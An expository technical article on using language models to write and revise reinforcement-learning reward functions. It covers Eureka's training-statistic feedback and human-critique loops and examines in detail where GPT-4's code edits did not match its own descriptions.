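# Human critique and automated training statistics as feedback for reward functions written by language models

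## How a language model revises a reward function, and what feedback it can receive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a reward function, a piece of code that gives the agent a number at each step. For a long time people mostly wrote this code by hand and rewrote it when the agent learned the wrong thing. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were sub-optimal.

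Since 2023, researchers have used large language models for much of the work of designing reward functions. The model writes a reward function, a computer trains an agent with it, and the model then receives feedback on the training and writes another version. The feedback can be a single number, a page of statistics, or a person's written criticism of a video of the agent. Researchers call this procedure iterative reward design.

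*The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into three roles: the model acts as the agent, plans sub-goals for it, or supplies its reward. A model in the reward role can output reward values directly or write code that computes them. The advantage of code is that a person can read it and change one line.

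### A robot that lifts a cube

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind on a shared benchmark called BIRD. In one example from the paper, a robot arm has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. At each step, the agent observes the state of the arm and the cube and chooses a movement. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to movements, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

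The designer could pay the agent 1 for a finished two-second hold and 0 for everything else. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never finish a hold, so it would have nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is to pay for progress as well:

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{hold}}$$

Each term is a reward component. The first rewards bringing the gripper to the cube, the second raising the cube, and the third keeping it up.

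The remedy can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose $R_{\text{reach}}$ gives 1 for every step with the gripper beside the cube, $R_{\text{lift}}$ gives 1 for every step with the cube in the air, and $R_{\text{hold}}$ gives 100 once, for a finished hold, which also ends the episode. An arm that finishes by step 150 receives at most 400, while one that keeps its gripper beside the cube for a full 500-step episode without lifting it receives 500. Training will favour the arm that never lifts the cube, and nothing in the reward function will show that anything is wrong.

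So the designer needs a second number, the task score, that the agent doesn't train on. Many papers call it fitness. For the cube, it could be the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten episodes give 0.8. The parked arm gets a high reward but a task score of zero.

### The reward design problem

With the two numbers apart, the designer's goal has a compact form, the reward design problem:

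$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

In this formula, $R$ is one candidate reward, and $M$ is the environment, which consists of the states the arm and cube can be in, the actions open to the agent, and how those actions change the state. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the learning procedure, which takes $R$, trains an agent in $M$, and returns a policy. $F$ scores that policy on the task. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance, since two training runs with the same reward can end differently. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all rewards the designer will consider, and $R^*$ is any member of that set with the highest average score.

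The best reward depends on the learner as well as the task, because the formula includes $\mathcal{A}$. Ma and colleagues point out that the same reward can perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change. The designer also can't determine $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$ from the code of $R$ alone. To evaluate each candidate, they have to train a policy with it and observe what the policy does.

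The distinction between reward and fitness goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which took it from evolution. Singh and colleagues put a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions that each gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and measured the fitness a learner gathered under each function over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

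The obvious reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly. The best reward gave the animal −0.05 per step when it was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had some such penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the animal didn't eat often enough, the same kind of failure as the parked robot arm.

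Singh and colleagues could search exhaustively because their rewards contained four numbers. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, used genetic programming, which treats small programs as a population, mutates and recombines them, and favours the fitter ones. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) presents genetic programming as a way around the poor scaling of exhaustive search. Other groups adjusted rewards by gradient methods or tuned the weights of components that a person had fixed beforehand. Ma and colleagues describe the early evolutionary work as a search over parameters inside ready-made templates. That description fits the weight tuning better than the work of Niekum and colleagues, who searched over programs. Their search was less constrained but needed a large number of evaluations.

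These older methods could make little use of explanations. A genetic algorithm selects which programs to breed by a numerical score, so it can't use a sentence such as "it drops the cube". From 2023 on, coding models could use the task description, the simulator's source code and a remark in plain English to revise a reward function. The choice of what feedback to give between attempts became a practical question only then. The models have also changed a good deal since. Ma and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4, while the BIRD experiments of 2026 used Claude Opus 5 to write the reward functions.

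### The loop

Most methods follow the same steps. The language model first generates candidate rewards, usually as Python functions, from a task description and some information about the environment. Benchmarks usually include a hand-written reward, called the reference reward, which the experimenters hide from the model. The method then checks that the code runs. In the BIRD experiments, a candidate had to parse, have the right inputs and outputs, and return finite values for one simulated step. Before training, some methods also test whether a candidate gives more reward to recorded successes than to recorded failures.

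Each surviving candidate is used to train one or more policies. The policies are then evaluated by the benchmark's task score, by a person watching a video, or by a vision-language model (VLM), which reads images as well as text. The method selects one or more candidates to build on. The model receives the selected code with feedback on it and writes revised versions, and the next round begins.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one such round in detail, using the Eureka method on a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and all passed the check. Eureka then trained a policy with each one for one million simulated steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of tests and the worst in none. Eureka kept the reward function that produced the best policy and showed the model how each of its components, including one for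 reaching and one for pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the function.

The spread from 0 to 89% came from one batch, with one model and one task. Picking a good reward function from a batch can therefore improve results a lot before any revision, which matters when interpreting every experiment in this field.

### Ranking signal and revision feedback

The loop uses feedback at two points. During selection, the ranking signal determines which candidate reward function is kept, and during revision, the revision feedback goes into the prompt to guide the next version. The same information often serves both purposes.

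Ranking alone can improve the best reward function found, even when the revision feedback is worthless. Suppose each reward function the model writes has a one-in-ten chance of being good, and the model learns nothing between attempts. A batch of eight contains at least one good reward function 57% of the time, and five such batches contain at least one over 98% of the time. With a reliable ranking signal, the best reward function so far would tend to improve from round to round, and a reader could easily credit the feedback for the improvement.

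Suppose a team replaces the task score with a person who watches the videos, picks the best one and types a comment for the model, and the robot gets better at holding the cube. The comment may have helped the model fix the hold component, or the improvement may have come only from the person rejecting candidates that the task score would have kept. The team can't tell which, because it changed both the selection method and the feedback at once. To separate the two effects, it would also have to run one experiment where the person picks but the model sees only the score, and another where the team picks by score but the model sees the person's comment.

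Published methods combine the two inputs in many ways. In *REvolve* (2024), human judgements of the trained policies serve as the fitness score used for ranking, and people's written remarks also go into the prompt. The interactive version of *Text2Reward* (2023) works on one reward at a time, with a person commenting on it, so it has no ranking.

Comparisons that change only one factor exist, but they are rarer. Ma and colleagues removed the component statistics from Eureka's prompt and kept selection by task score, so only the revision feedback changed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares two methods that differ only in the setting for the ranking signal, with one ranking by a VLM's rating and the other by the reference reward. This comparison may be slightly less clean than it looks, because under the same protocol, methods that rank by the benchmark's own signal also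 pass that signal to the model as feedback, so the prompt probably changed along with the ranking.

Better instructions can also produce gains that get attributed to revision. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, compared rewards written in one go with rewards refined over several rounds. They acknowledge that in their main comparison the refined condition also had extra standing advice on how rewards go wrong, so the gap does not measure the effect of feedback. They therefore ran a further comparison with matched prompts.

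### Six kinds of feedback

A policy might reach the cube and lift it but let go too early in six out of ten episodes. The language model could receive feedback on this failure in any of the following forms, illustrated with invented samples.

| Kind of feedback | Sample for the cube | What the model learns | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "Task score: 0.4" | How good the whole attempt was | Code that can recognise success | Which component is at fault, and why |
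| Training statistics | "Reach rose from 0.2 to 0.9, lift from 0.0 to 0.8; hold stayed near 0.1" | Which components training managed to raise | Automatic logging and a longer prompt | What the movement looks like; anything no component measures |
| Trajectories | "Step 180: cube at target height. Step 195: gripper opens. Step 200: cube on table" | The order of events in a run | A great deal of text for each run | Whether the run is typical; which events the designer minds |
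| Preference comparison | "The second video is better than the first" | Which of two behaviours to move towards | Someone has to watch both videos | The reason, the size of the gap, and whether either is any good |
| Human critique | "It gets the cube up and then drops it. Pay more for holding on" | The fault, and sometimes a remedy | A person's attention in every round | Whatever a video hides, such as grip force; exact weights |
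| Model-written critique | "Reach 5/5, lift 5/5, hold 1/5: the gripper opens too soon" | Much the same as from a human critique | Extra model calls | Any assurance that the critic saw the event correctly |

Some kinds of feedback are more useful for choosing among candidate reward functions, and others for revising them. A preference comparison works well for ranking candidates, but gives the model very little to act on in a prompt. A critique such as "it drops the cube" helps the model find the line of code to change, but it doesn't help anyone choose between eight candidates that all drop the cube. The bare score can be used for both, which may be partly why it is so common.

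To produce training statistics, the model has to write each reward function so that it reports its components separately, and the training program records their values at intervals. The prompts of *RF-Agent* (2026) give the model these values together with success rates and episode lengths, and add the maximum, mean and minimum of each. For the dropped cube, these statistics nearly identify the problem, because the hold component stays flat while the others rise. But the statistics cover only what the reward function already measures. If the arm slams the cube around while lifting it and no component tracks speed or force, every number can look fine.

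The work of giving human feedback grows with the size of the search. In the BIRD experiments, one search usually meant five rounds of eight candidates. Commenting only on the winner of each round takes five comments, while comparing every pair of videos in each round takes 140 comparisons. A VLM can do this work instead, but it works from a sample of the video. The judge in those experiments received twenty frames per run, so in a 500-step episode the frames were about 25 steps apart, and a brief slip of the gripper can be missed.

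### Two meanings of "sparse"

Papers in this field use the word "sparse" for two unrelated things. A sparse reward is one that the agent rarely receives, such as a single point for a finished hold. Wang and colleagues use this sense when they describe tasks as sparse. In one of their tasks, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal before it receives any reward. Ma and colleagues use "Sparse" as the name of a baseline that trains the agent directly on the task score. That score is a yes or no on their two-handed manipulation tasks, but its form varies on their other tasks.

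In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) calls feedback sparse when the prompt gives the language model only its previous code and one average score, and dense when it also includes several other measures of the outcome, with a definition of each. This is independent of whether the reward itself is sparse or dense. For example, the three-part cube reward is dense because the agent receives reward at nearly every step, but the feedback is still sparse if the only result the language model gets is an average score of 0.4.

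Gallego also describes a problem with using a score alone, which he calls feedback aliasing, where different failures produce the same number. In Cleanup, one of his two test games, ten players share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, and the cleaner loses a point for doing so. If too few players clean, the apples stop growing, but if too many do, the points lost to cleaning cancel out the gain. Both mistakes can produce the same average score, though they need opposite corrections. The additional measures distinguish them, since too little cleaning leads to low sustainability (the apples run out early) and too much leads to low equality (the cleaners lose points while the others eat).

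The cube task has the same problem. An arm that never reaches the cube scores 0, and so does an arm that lifts it perfectly but always lets go after one second. A language model that receives only the score has to guess which revision to make. The first arm needs a larger reward for approaching the cube, while the second may need a smaller one, or a larger reward for holding it.

The results fit this account. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the policies, dense feedback raised the collective score in Cleanup from 1.79 to 2.75. It made almost no difference (4.58 against 4.59) in Gathering, a simpler game where Gallego argues that no such ambiguity exists. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain in Cleanup was smaller, from 1.14 to 1.37. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each condition had three independent runs and the ranges of the two conditions in Cleanup overlap for both models. Gallego's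 models also wrote the players' policies directly. A model that writes rewards has a harder job, because its edits affect the behaviour reported in its feedback only through a learning algorithm.

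## Eureka: training statistics for each reward component against a bare task score

Eureka's training statistics describe how each reward component changed while the agent was learning, whereas Gallego's extra measures describe how a finished game went. Ma and colleagues tested whether a model revises rewards better with these statistics than with the task score alone.

### The search

Eureka needs a short task description, the source code of the simulated environment and a function that computes the task score. A script extracts the part of the source code that computes the agent's observations. The language model receives this excerpt, which shows the available variables, such as fingertip positions or torso speed, but no existing reward. Ma and colleagues add only general advice on writing rewards and an instruction to return each component separately.

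The language model, an early version of GPT-4 called gpt-4-0314, uses these inputs to write 16 candidate rewards independently. Some candidates crashed, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment. Eureka trains one policy with each working candidate, using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The model then writes 16 revised versions of the candidate with the highest task score. One search has five rounds, so it tries 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each task, and each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

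The prompt keeps only the best candidate from the latest round and its statistics. If the third round's best candidate is worse than the second's, the fourth round still starts from the third's. Eureka also stores the best candidate of the whole search and returns it at the end.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with the Isaac Gym simulator and included balancing a pole, making a humanoid run and turning an object in a robot hand. In the other twenty, a pair of robot hands had to do things like open a bottle or throw an object from one palm to the other. Eureka's rewards beat the reference rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure measures the whole system, including selection.

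### What the model gets between rounds

Ma and colleagues call their feedback "reward reflection". It consists of training statistics from about ten points spread over the run, and the prompt adds three rules for reading them:

1. If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole reward function.
2. If a component has nearly the same value throughout training, the learning algorithm can't optimise it as written. Change its scale or its temperature, rewrite it, or discard it.
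3. If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

A temperature is a constant inside an exponential that sets how sharply a component responds. For example, $e^{-20d}$ falls faster than $e^{-2d}$ as the distance $d$ to a target grows. The model must go through every component this way before it writes new code.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for supplying these statistics instead of a bare task score. One is credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of something is responsible for the result. The task score doesn't show why a reward function works or fails, as with the cube arm that scored 0.4.

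The other reason is that a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm, and the statistics show how far the algorithm in use raised each component. This mattered in the Eureka experiments because Ma and colleagues kept the benchmarks' PPO settings, which the benchmark designers had tuned for their own hand-written rewards.

### Removing the component values

To test the idea, Ma and colleagues left the selection of candidates unchanged and reduced the feedback to snapshots of the task score during training. They ran this comparison on the nine Isaac Gym tasks and measured the result with a normalised score:

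$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{F_{\text{method}} - F_{\text{sparse}}}{\left|F_{\text{human}} - F_{\text{sparse}}\right|}$$

Here $F_{\text{method}}$ is the task score reached with the method's reward, $F_{\text{human}}$ the score reached with the reference reward, and $F_{\text{sparse}}$ the score reached by training directly on the task score. A method that only matches direct training gets 0, and one that matches the human designers gets 1.

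Without the component values, the average normalised score fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger on tasks with many observed variables, which range from 4 numbers for the pole to 211 for the ShadowHand, a five-fingered robot hand. Ma and colleagues averaged over the searches here, although their other experiments report the best of the five searches on each task, because the average better reveals a change in how the model behaves. This was sensible, since the best of five searches can look fine even when the other four have become much worse.

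The reduced prompt still showed the model whether the score had risen early, late or not at all, so the comparison might understate what a model loses when it gets only a final score. But without the component values, rules 2 and 3 no longer applied. The 28.6% therefore reflects the combined effect of the values and the advice on how to read them, and a model that got the values without the rules might have gained less.

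A single task can distort the average, because normalised scores have no upper limit and the denominator is tiny when the reference reward barely beats direct training. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet has a normalised score of 11.98. Ma and colleagues capped each task's score at 3 when they calculated their headline average over 29 tasks, but they mention no cap for the ablation.

In *RF-Agent*'s rerun with GPT-4o, Eureka averaged 2.00 over seven Isaac Gym tasks, and the published task scores imply that the cabinet task alone supplied almost half of the summed score. If the 2023 ablation had a similar outlier, that one task could have changed the 28.6% figure considerably. But Ma and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks with more observed variables than the cabinet's 23, so the cabinet probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

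### Revising against starting afresh

Ma and colleagues also controlled for the improvement that comes merely from picking the best of many attempts. They had the model write 32 first attempts, as many candidates as in two rounds of Eureka, then trained a policy with each and kept the best one. On both benchmarks, the best one did worse than Eureka after two rounds.

So something in the second prompt helped the model. The prompt contained working code, a score and the component statistics, and this test can't separate their effects. Perhaps the model improved only because it started from the best of 16 programs rather than from scratch. The ablation of the component values partly separates the effect of the statistics, since the model had the winning code and saw how the score changed during training in both conditions. The test of the second prompt also covers only one revision, and Ma and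 colleagues don't report how the full five rounds compare with 80 first attempts.

Each candidate reward in these searches had one training run, and only the final rewards had five. A candidate could therefore score highest in its round by luck and become the starting point for the next 16 candidates. Running five searches per task averages out some of this luck in the summary figures, but not in any single step from one reward to the next.

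### A hand that turns an object

Ma and colleagues print two such steps in full. In one, the ShadowHand has to turn an object to a target orientation. When it succeeds, the simulator sets a new random target, and the task score counts consecutive successes.

The first reward had one component, $e^{-20d}$, where $d$ measures how far the object's orientation is from the target. The component's average value rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34. Over the same period, the task score rose from 0.83 to 8.83, with a peak of 9.29.

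The agent learned very well from this component alone, although by rule 2 it looks like a failure because its value barely changes for nine tenths of training. The value stays flat because the target keeps moving. With the formula in the code, an object 90 degrees off earns about 0.05 per step, one 57 degrees off earns 0.29, and one close enough to count as a success earns 0.99. After a success, the target jumps and the reward drops again. If the hand learns to make the same turn in half the time, the average reward per step stays the same while the number of successes doubles.

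GPT-4 didn't fall into this trap. It judged the component "mostly adequate", left it alone and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, to encourage stable movement. With $\omega$ for the speed of rotation, the new penalty was:

$$P(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-10(\omega - 5)} & \text{if } \omega > 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

GPT-4 described this as a penalty for large angular velocities. The formula does nearly the opposite:

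| Speed of rotation | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | practically 0 |

The penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, so at twice the threshold there is essentially no penalty. When the object spins slightly too fast, the agent can escape the penalty by speeding it up as well as by slowing it down. Subtracting $1 - e^{-10(\omega-5)}$ above the threshold would have done what GPT-4 described, because that expression starts at zero and grows with speed.

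The task score still rose, from 9.29 to 10.43. Ma and colleagues also print a further revision of this reward to illustrate accumulated improvements. It has a different threshold and temperature, but the exponent still has the wrong sign.

The training statistics were unlikely to reveal the mistake. A working penalty has a low average once the agent has learned to avoid high speeds, but this faulty one also has a low average if the object spins fast all the time.

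The rotation component probably also has a fault that is equally hard to see in the log. The code stores orientations as quaternions, sets of four numbers in which a set and its negative represent the same orientation. The formula for $d$ gives such a pair the largest possible distance, so the component can give almost no reward when the object is in exactly the right orientation.

### A humanoid that runs

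In the other printed step, a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible. The statistics had already been useful once in this search. An earlier reward contained a component whose logged values were all zero, and GPT-4 dropped it. The next version had two components, one for forward speed $v$ and one for the height $h$ of the torso:

$$R = e^{v} + e^{h}$$

During training, the speed component rose from about 1 to a maximum of 235.5. The posture component stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. The best task score was 3.79.

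Rules 2 and 3 both apply here. Posture is flat, and speed is about seventy times as large. GPT-4 noticed that the posture values were nearly identical throughout and set out to balance the components. It raised the temperature of the speed component from 1 to 5 and that of the posture component from 1 to 10, and it added a cost for energy use:

$$R = e^{v/5} + e^{h/10} - e^{\lVert a \rVert/5}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the overall strength of the motor commands.

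With the new temperatures, the speed component becomes $e^{v/5}$, the fifth root of $e^{v}$, and the posture component becomes $e^{h/10}$, the tenth root of $e^{h}$. If the behaviour stayed the same, the speed component would peak at about $235.5^{1/5} \approx 3.0$, and the posture component would lie between $3.02^{1/10} \approx 1.117$ and $3.33^{1/10} \approx 1.128$.

| | Old reward | New reward, same behaviour |
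|---|---|---|
| Highest value of speed component | 235.5 | about 3.0 |
| Highest value of posture component | 3.33 | about 1.13 |
| Ratio of the two | about 71 | about 2.6 |
| Range of posture component over training | 0.31 | about 0.01 |

The edit fixed the scale but made the posture component even flatter, although GPT-4 had criticized it for being flat. An agent learns from differences in reward between ways of moving, so a component that varies by only 0.01 gives it almost nothing to learn from. Relative to the range of the speed component, posture's range rose from roughly 1/750 to 1/180, so posture gained a little influence but remained close to irrelevant.

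The word "temperature" may be part of the trouble. In the ShadowHand reward the temperature multiplies the exponent, so a higher value makes the component sharper, while in the humanoid reward it divides the exponent, so a higher value makes the component less sharp. Rule 2 recommends changing the temperature without specifying whether to raise or lower it.

The task score rose to 4.37. GPT-4 changed two temperatures and added a component at the same time, so the score doesn't show which edit helped. The rise could also have been chance. In *RF-Agent*'s GPT-4o rerun of Eureka, five training runs with the same final reward had a standard deviation of 0.88 on the humanoid and 0.91 on the ShadowHand. If the 2023 runs were about as noisy, two runs with identical rewards would typically differ by about as much as the gains in these examples, 0.58 and 1.14.

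### What the numbers can diagnose

Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the benchmark's reference reward rather than from scratch. One of these shows the statistics working as intended. In this task, one robot hand must hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and together they must bring the spout to the bucket. The reference reward subtracts the distance between each hand and its handle, and adds a pouring component only when both hands are close enough. Training with this reward gave a success rate of 0.11.

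The success rate was near zero because the distance penalties outweighed the reward for pouring. In the log, the pouring component never averaged more than 0.12, while the two penalties together averaged about 1.3. GPT-4 pointed to the small pouring component and the near-zero success rate, raised the weight of pouring to five and compressed the distance penalties. With the spout 0.1 from the bucket, the pouring component rose from 0.3 to 4.0, and the penalties for the same hand positions fell from 1.3 to about 0.3. After this one revision, the success rate was 0.91. Under Rule 1, GPT-4 should have rewritten the whole reward function, but it did better by adjusting the existing components.

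The statistics are good at exposing problems of scale. A model can't easily predict from the code that one component will be seventy times as large as another, because that depends on what the agent learns to do, but two lines of the log make it obvious.

The statistics also show which components are flat, but the reason is harder to establish. The discarded humanoid component stayed at zero and seems to have provided no learning signal. The ShadowHand's rotation component was flat because its target kept moving. The humanoid's posture component was 3.26 at the first checkpoint and 3.27 at the last, so the torso may have been at a reasonable height all along. Under Rule 2, all three are flat because the algorithm can't optimise them, but this explanation fits only the first.

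This feedback cannot reveal whether an edit does what the model claims. Besides the inverted spin penalty and the flattened posture component, GPT-4 made a similar mistake in a task where one hand throws an object to the other. The rotation component was flat, and GPT-4 proposed to make the reward more sensitive to rotation. But its new code lowered the coefficient on rotation in the exponent from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised the one on distance from 10 to 12.5. The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. The benchmark counts a catch as successful if the object ends up close enough to the target, whatever its rotation, so the edit may have helped because it did the opposite of what GPT-4 had proposed.

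A 2023 model made these mistakes, and current models probably make fewer of them. But the task score can rise after a lucky error as well as after a correct repair, and using a better model doesn't make the score any more useful for distinguishing the two. A simpler check, evaluating the new component at a handful of speeds or distances to see whether it increases where it should, would catch most of these errors.

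The statistics also don't show whether the resulting behaviour is what people want. The humanoid's log contains its speed, torso height and episode length, and a policy could do well on all three with a gait that no person would call running. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes a related criticism, that Eureka relies on an existing task score and can't define good performance by itself. If the score leaves something out, detailed statistics on how the components affected that score can't make up for the omission. Ma and colleagues accept this limit, and for the humanoid's gait they ran a separate experiment in which a person's written comments replaced the statistics.

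### The same prompt three years later

Eureka's feedback has stayed in use longer than the model it was written for. The appendix of *RF-Agent* describes its feedback as inherited from Eureka. The prompts keep Eureka's sentence introducing the tracked values and, in slightly different words, its rules about flat and oversized components. They drop the call for a complete rewrite and the list of remedies for a flat component. In their place, *RF-Agent* has separate prompts for different kinds of revision, such as changing the structure of a reward, changing only its weights, or combining parts of several successful rewards. Its search is also new and uses the whole history of attempts instead of the latest winner.

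Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, reuse Eureka's opening instructions and all three of its rules almost word for word. Their method keeps reward components in a permanent pool, so a component that worked in one round is available in later ones. They therefore change the remedy for a near-zero score to removing misleading components and adding new ones.

Liu and colleagues also assign credit partly by calculation. For each component, they correlate its curve over training with the curve of the task score, and then correlate the changes in the two curves. They allow for a delay between the curves, since a component may improve before the score does. The average of the two correlations counts as much as the language model's own judgement in setting the component's weight. When they removed this calculation and let the model choose the weights, performance on three test tasks fell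 to 63.9% of the full method's on average, though most of that drop came from a block-stacking task with very uneven results. Correlation is also weak evidence that a component deserves credit, because a component can rise with the score when the agent is improving for some other reason.

Neither paper tests Eureka without the component values in the prompt, so neither shows whether the 28.6% would be the same with a newer model. There is reason to doubt that it would. In *RF-Agent*, Eureka's average normalised score on seven tasks was 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o, with the same kind of feedback and the same number of candidates. The cabinet task accounts for about three quarters of that difference, but the stronger model also did better on each of the other six. A stronger model might make better use of the component values, or it might benefit less from them because it already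 writes better-scaled rewards. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only the feedback, which is how *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests individual design choices.

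## Eureka with a human critic: teaching a simulated humanoid to run

The humanoid's task score measures only how far it moves forward at each step, so a fast gait can score well even if it doesn't look like running. To judge the gait, Ma and colleagues had a person watch the trained humanoid and type a comment, which replaced the training statistics in GPT-4's prompt.

They also had GPT-4 write one reward per round instead of 16, so there were no others to rank it against. Each new reward replaced the last, whether or not the humanoid had improved, so any progress had to come from the revisions or from luck in training.

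Ma and colleagues call this a new form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual form trains a model on many human judgements, whereas here four short comments changed the reward function's code and only the humanoid was retrained. They kept the comments as colloquial as possible so that writing them would take no expertise.

### Five rewards and four comments

GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized energy use and joints at their limits. It also included a fixed penalty for tipping over, but no term describing a gait. The humanoid learned to move in what the human critic called a "forward squat jump", and the critic asked for forward running instead.

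GPT-4 added three terms: a reward for alternating the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground, and a bonus for an upright torso. The penalty was a strange choice, since running differs from walking in that both feet leave the ground at once.

The humanoid now did a "duck walk". The person wrote that the legs were alternating but the torso was very low. The reward had ignored height, and the upright bonus could not have prevented the crouch because it measures tilt, so a squatting humanoid with a vertical torso receives the full bonus. After this comment, GPT-4 doubled the upright bonus, added a bonus for height, and set the reward to −1 whenever the torso was below a height of 1.0. The −1 replaced any reward for speed, so the humanoid no longer benefited from running in a crouch.

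In the third video, the humanoid hopped forward on one foot. GPT-4 added a penalty for unequal use of the legs and another for fast rotation of the torso. It also said it was increasing the upright bonus, but the weight in the code stayed at 2. It left out the low-torso penalty and the height bonus without saying so.

In the fourth comment, which wasn't about the video, the person had noticed that the low-torso penalty was gone and asked GPT-4 to add it back. GPT-4 restored the penalty exactly as before, but not the height bonus, which the person hadn't mentioned.

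| Term in the reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Costs for energy, joint limits and tipping over | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Difference between the legs | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty for both feet off the ground | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Upright bonus (weight) | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-torso penalty | – | – | yes | – | yes |
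| Height bonus | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Penalty for unequal use of the legs | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Penalty for fast rotation | – | – | – | yes | yes |

The fourth comment is worded as casually as the other three, but to write it, the person had to compare two versions of the code, or at least GPT-4's summaries of them. Ma and colleagues propose that in future work a VLM could watch the videos and write the comments. A VLM given only the video would have missed the deletion, as would a human viewer.

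Eureka's usual feedback probably wouldn't have revealed the deletion either. A deleted component has no line in the training log, and the usual prompt contains only the latest reward, so GPT-4 would have had no record that the penalty had existed. In this experiment, though, GPT-4 probably saw the whole conversation, because its last reply mentions the "duck walk", a phrase from two rounds earlier that appears in neither the fourth reward nor the fourth comment. That would be another difference from the standard loop.

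### What the comments became in code

As long as the humanoid hasn't tipped over, the final reward comes to this:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } h < 1 \text{ or } \lVert \omega \rVert_1 > 1 \\ v + 2u + |q_1 - q_2| - |q_1 + q_2 - 1| - c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso, $\omega$ its (rescaled) speed of rotation about three axes, $v$ the forward speed and $u$ the uprightness, which is 1 when the torso is vertical. GPT-4's code treats $q_1$ and $q_2$ as the positions of the two legs. $c$ contains the remaining penalties, including the one for having both feet off the ground.

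The humanoid's observation is a list of 108 numbers, and GPT-4's code refers to them by position. The environment's source code gives their order, so a reader can check whether each reward term uses the number it is meant to use. The terms for speed, height, uprightness and rotation all use the correct numbers.

The term meant to penalize having both feet off the ground reads the forces at two joints instead of the separate force sensors, which come later in the list. It also adds up its count over all the humanoids training in parallel and subtracts the same total from each, so an individual humanoid could hardly affect its own penalty by keeping a foot down. This may have been fortunate, because running involves moments when both feet are off the ground.

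The leg terms have problems too. They use the first two joint positions in the list, but the source code doesn't name the joints. Ma and colleagues print the observations of a similar humanoid in MuJoCo, another simulator, where the first two joint angles both belong to the waist. If Isaac Gym orders its joints similarly, the term meant to reward alternating legs instead rewarded bending and twisting at the waist.

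Even if the two numbers did describe the legs, the term $|q_1 - q_2|$ would reward any difference between them at each moment, so a humanoid that kept one leg bent and the other straight would receive the reward at every step without ever alternating. Hopping on one foot is close to that. The later penalty for unequal use doesn't fix this, because it is zero whenever the two positions add up to 1, whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 1 and 0. The difference term also gives the unequal pair a bonus of 1 and the equal pair nothing.

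The person described the faults well, but GPT-4 turned only some of the descriptions into working code. It had the same trouble with numerical feedback, as with the spin penalty that shrank at high speeds. A comment on a video shows that something is still wrong, which a rising task score may not, but it can't show that a reward term uses the wrong number.

The terms for torso height and rotation are the most likely causes of the steadier gait that Ma and colleagues report. Chance may have contributed, since a second training run with the same code might have produced a different gait. The person's last comment doesn't describe the humanoid's behaviour, so there is no written record of whether the hopping had stopped before the low-torso penalty came back.

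Training statistics might have exposed the faulty feet term, because its value would have been unrelated to anything the humanoid did. But the five rewards in this dialogue return only a total and whether to end the episode, so there were no component values to log. Ma and colleagues used the comments instead of the statistics and did not try using both together.

### What twenty viewers preferred

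Ma and colleagues asked 20 students to compare two videos, shown in random order. One showed the humanoid trained with the fifth reward from the dialogue, and the other showed it trained with the best reward from the ordinary Eureka search. The participants were graduate and undergraduate students with varying knowledge of reinforcement learning, and none was involved in the research.

Fifteen people preferred the humanoid from the dialogue and five preferred the other. On the project page, Ma and colleagues describe this as a preference "by a wide margin". The preferred humanoid was about a quarter slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53.

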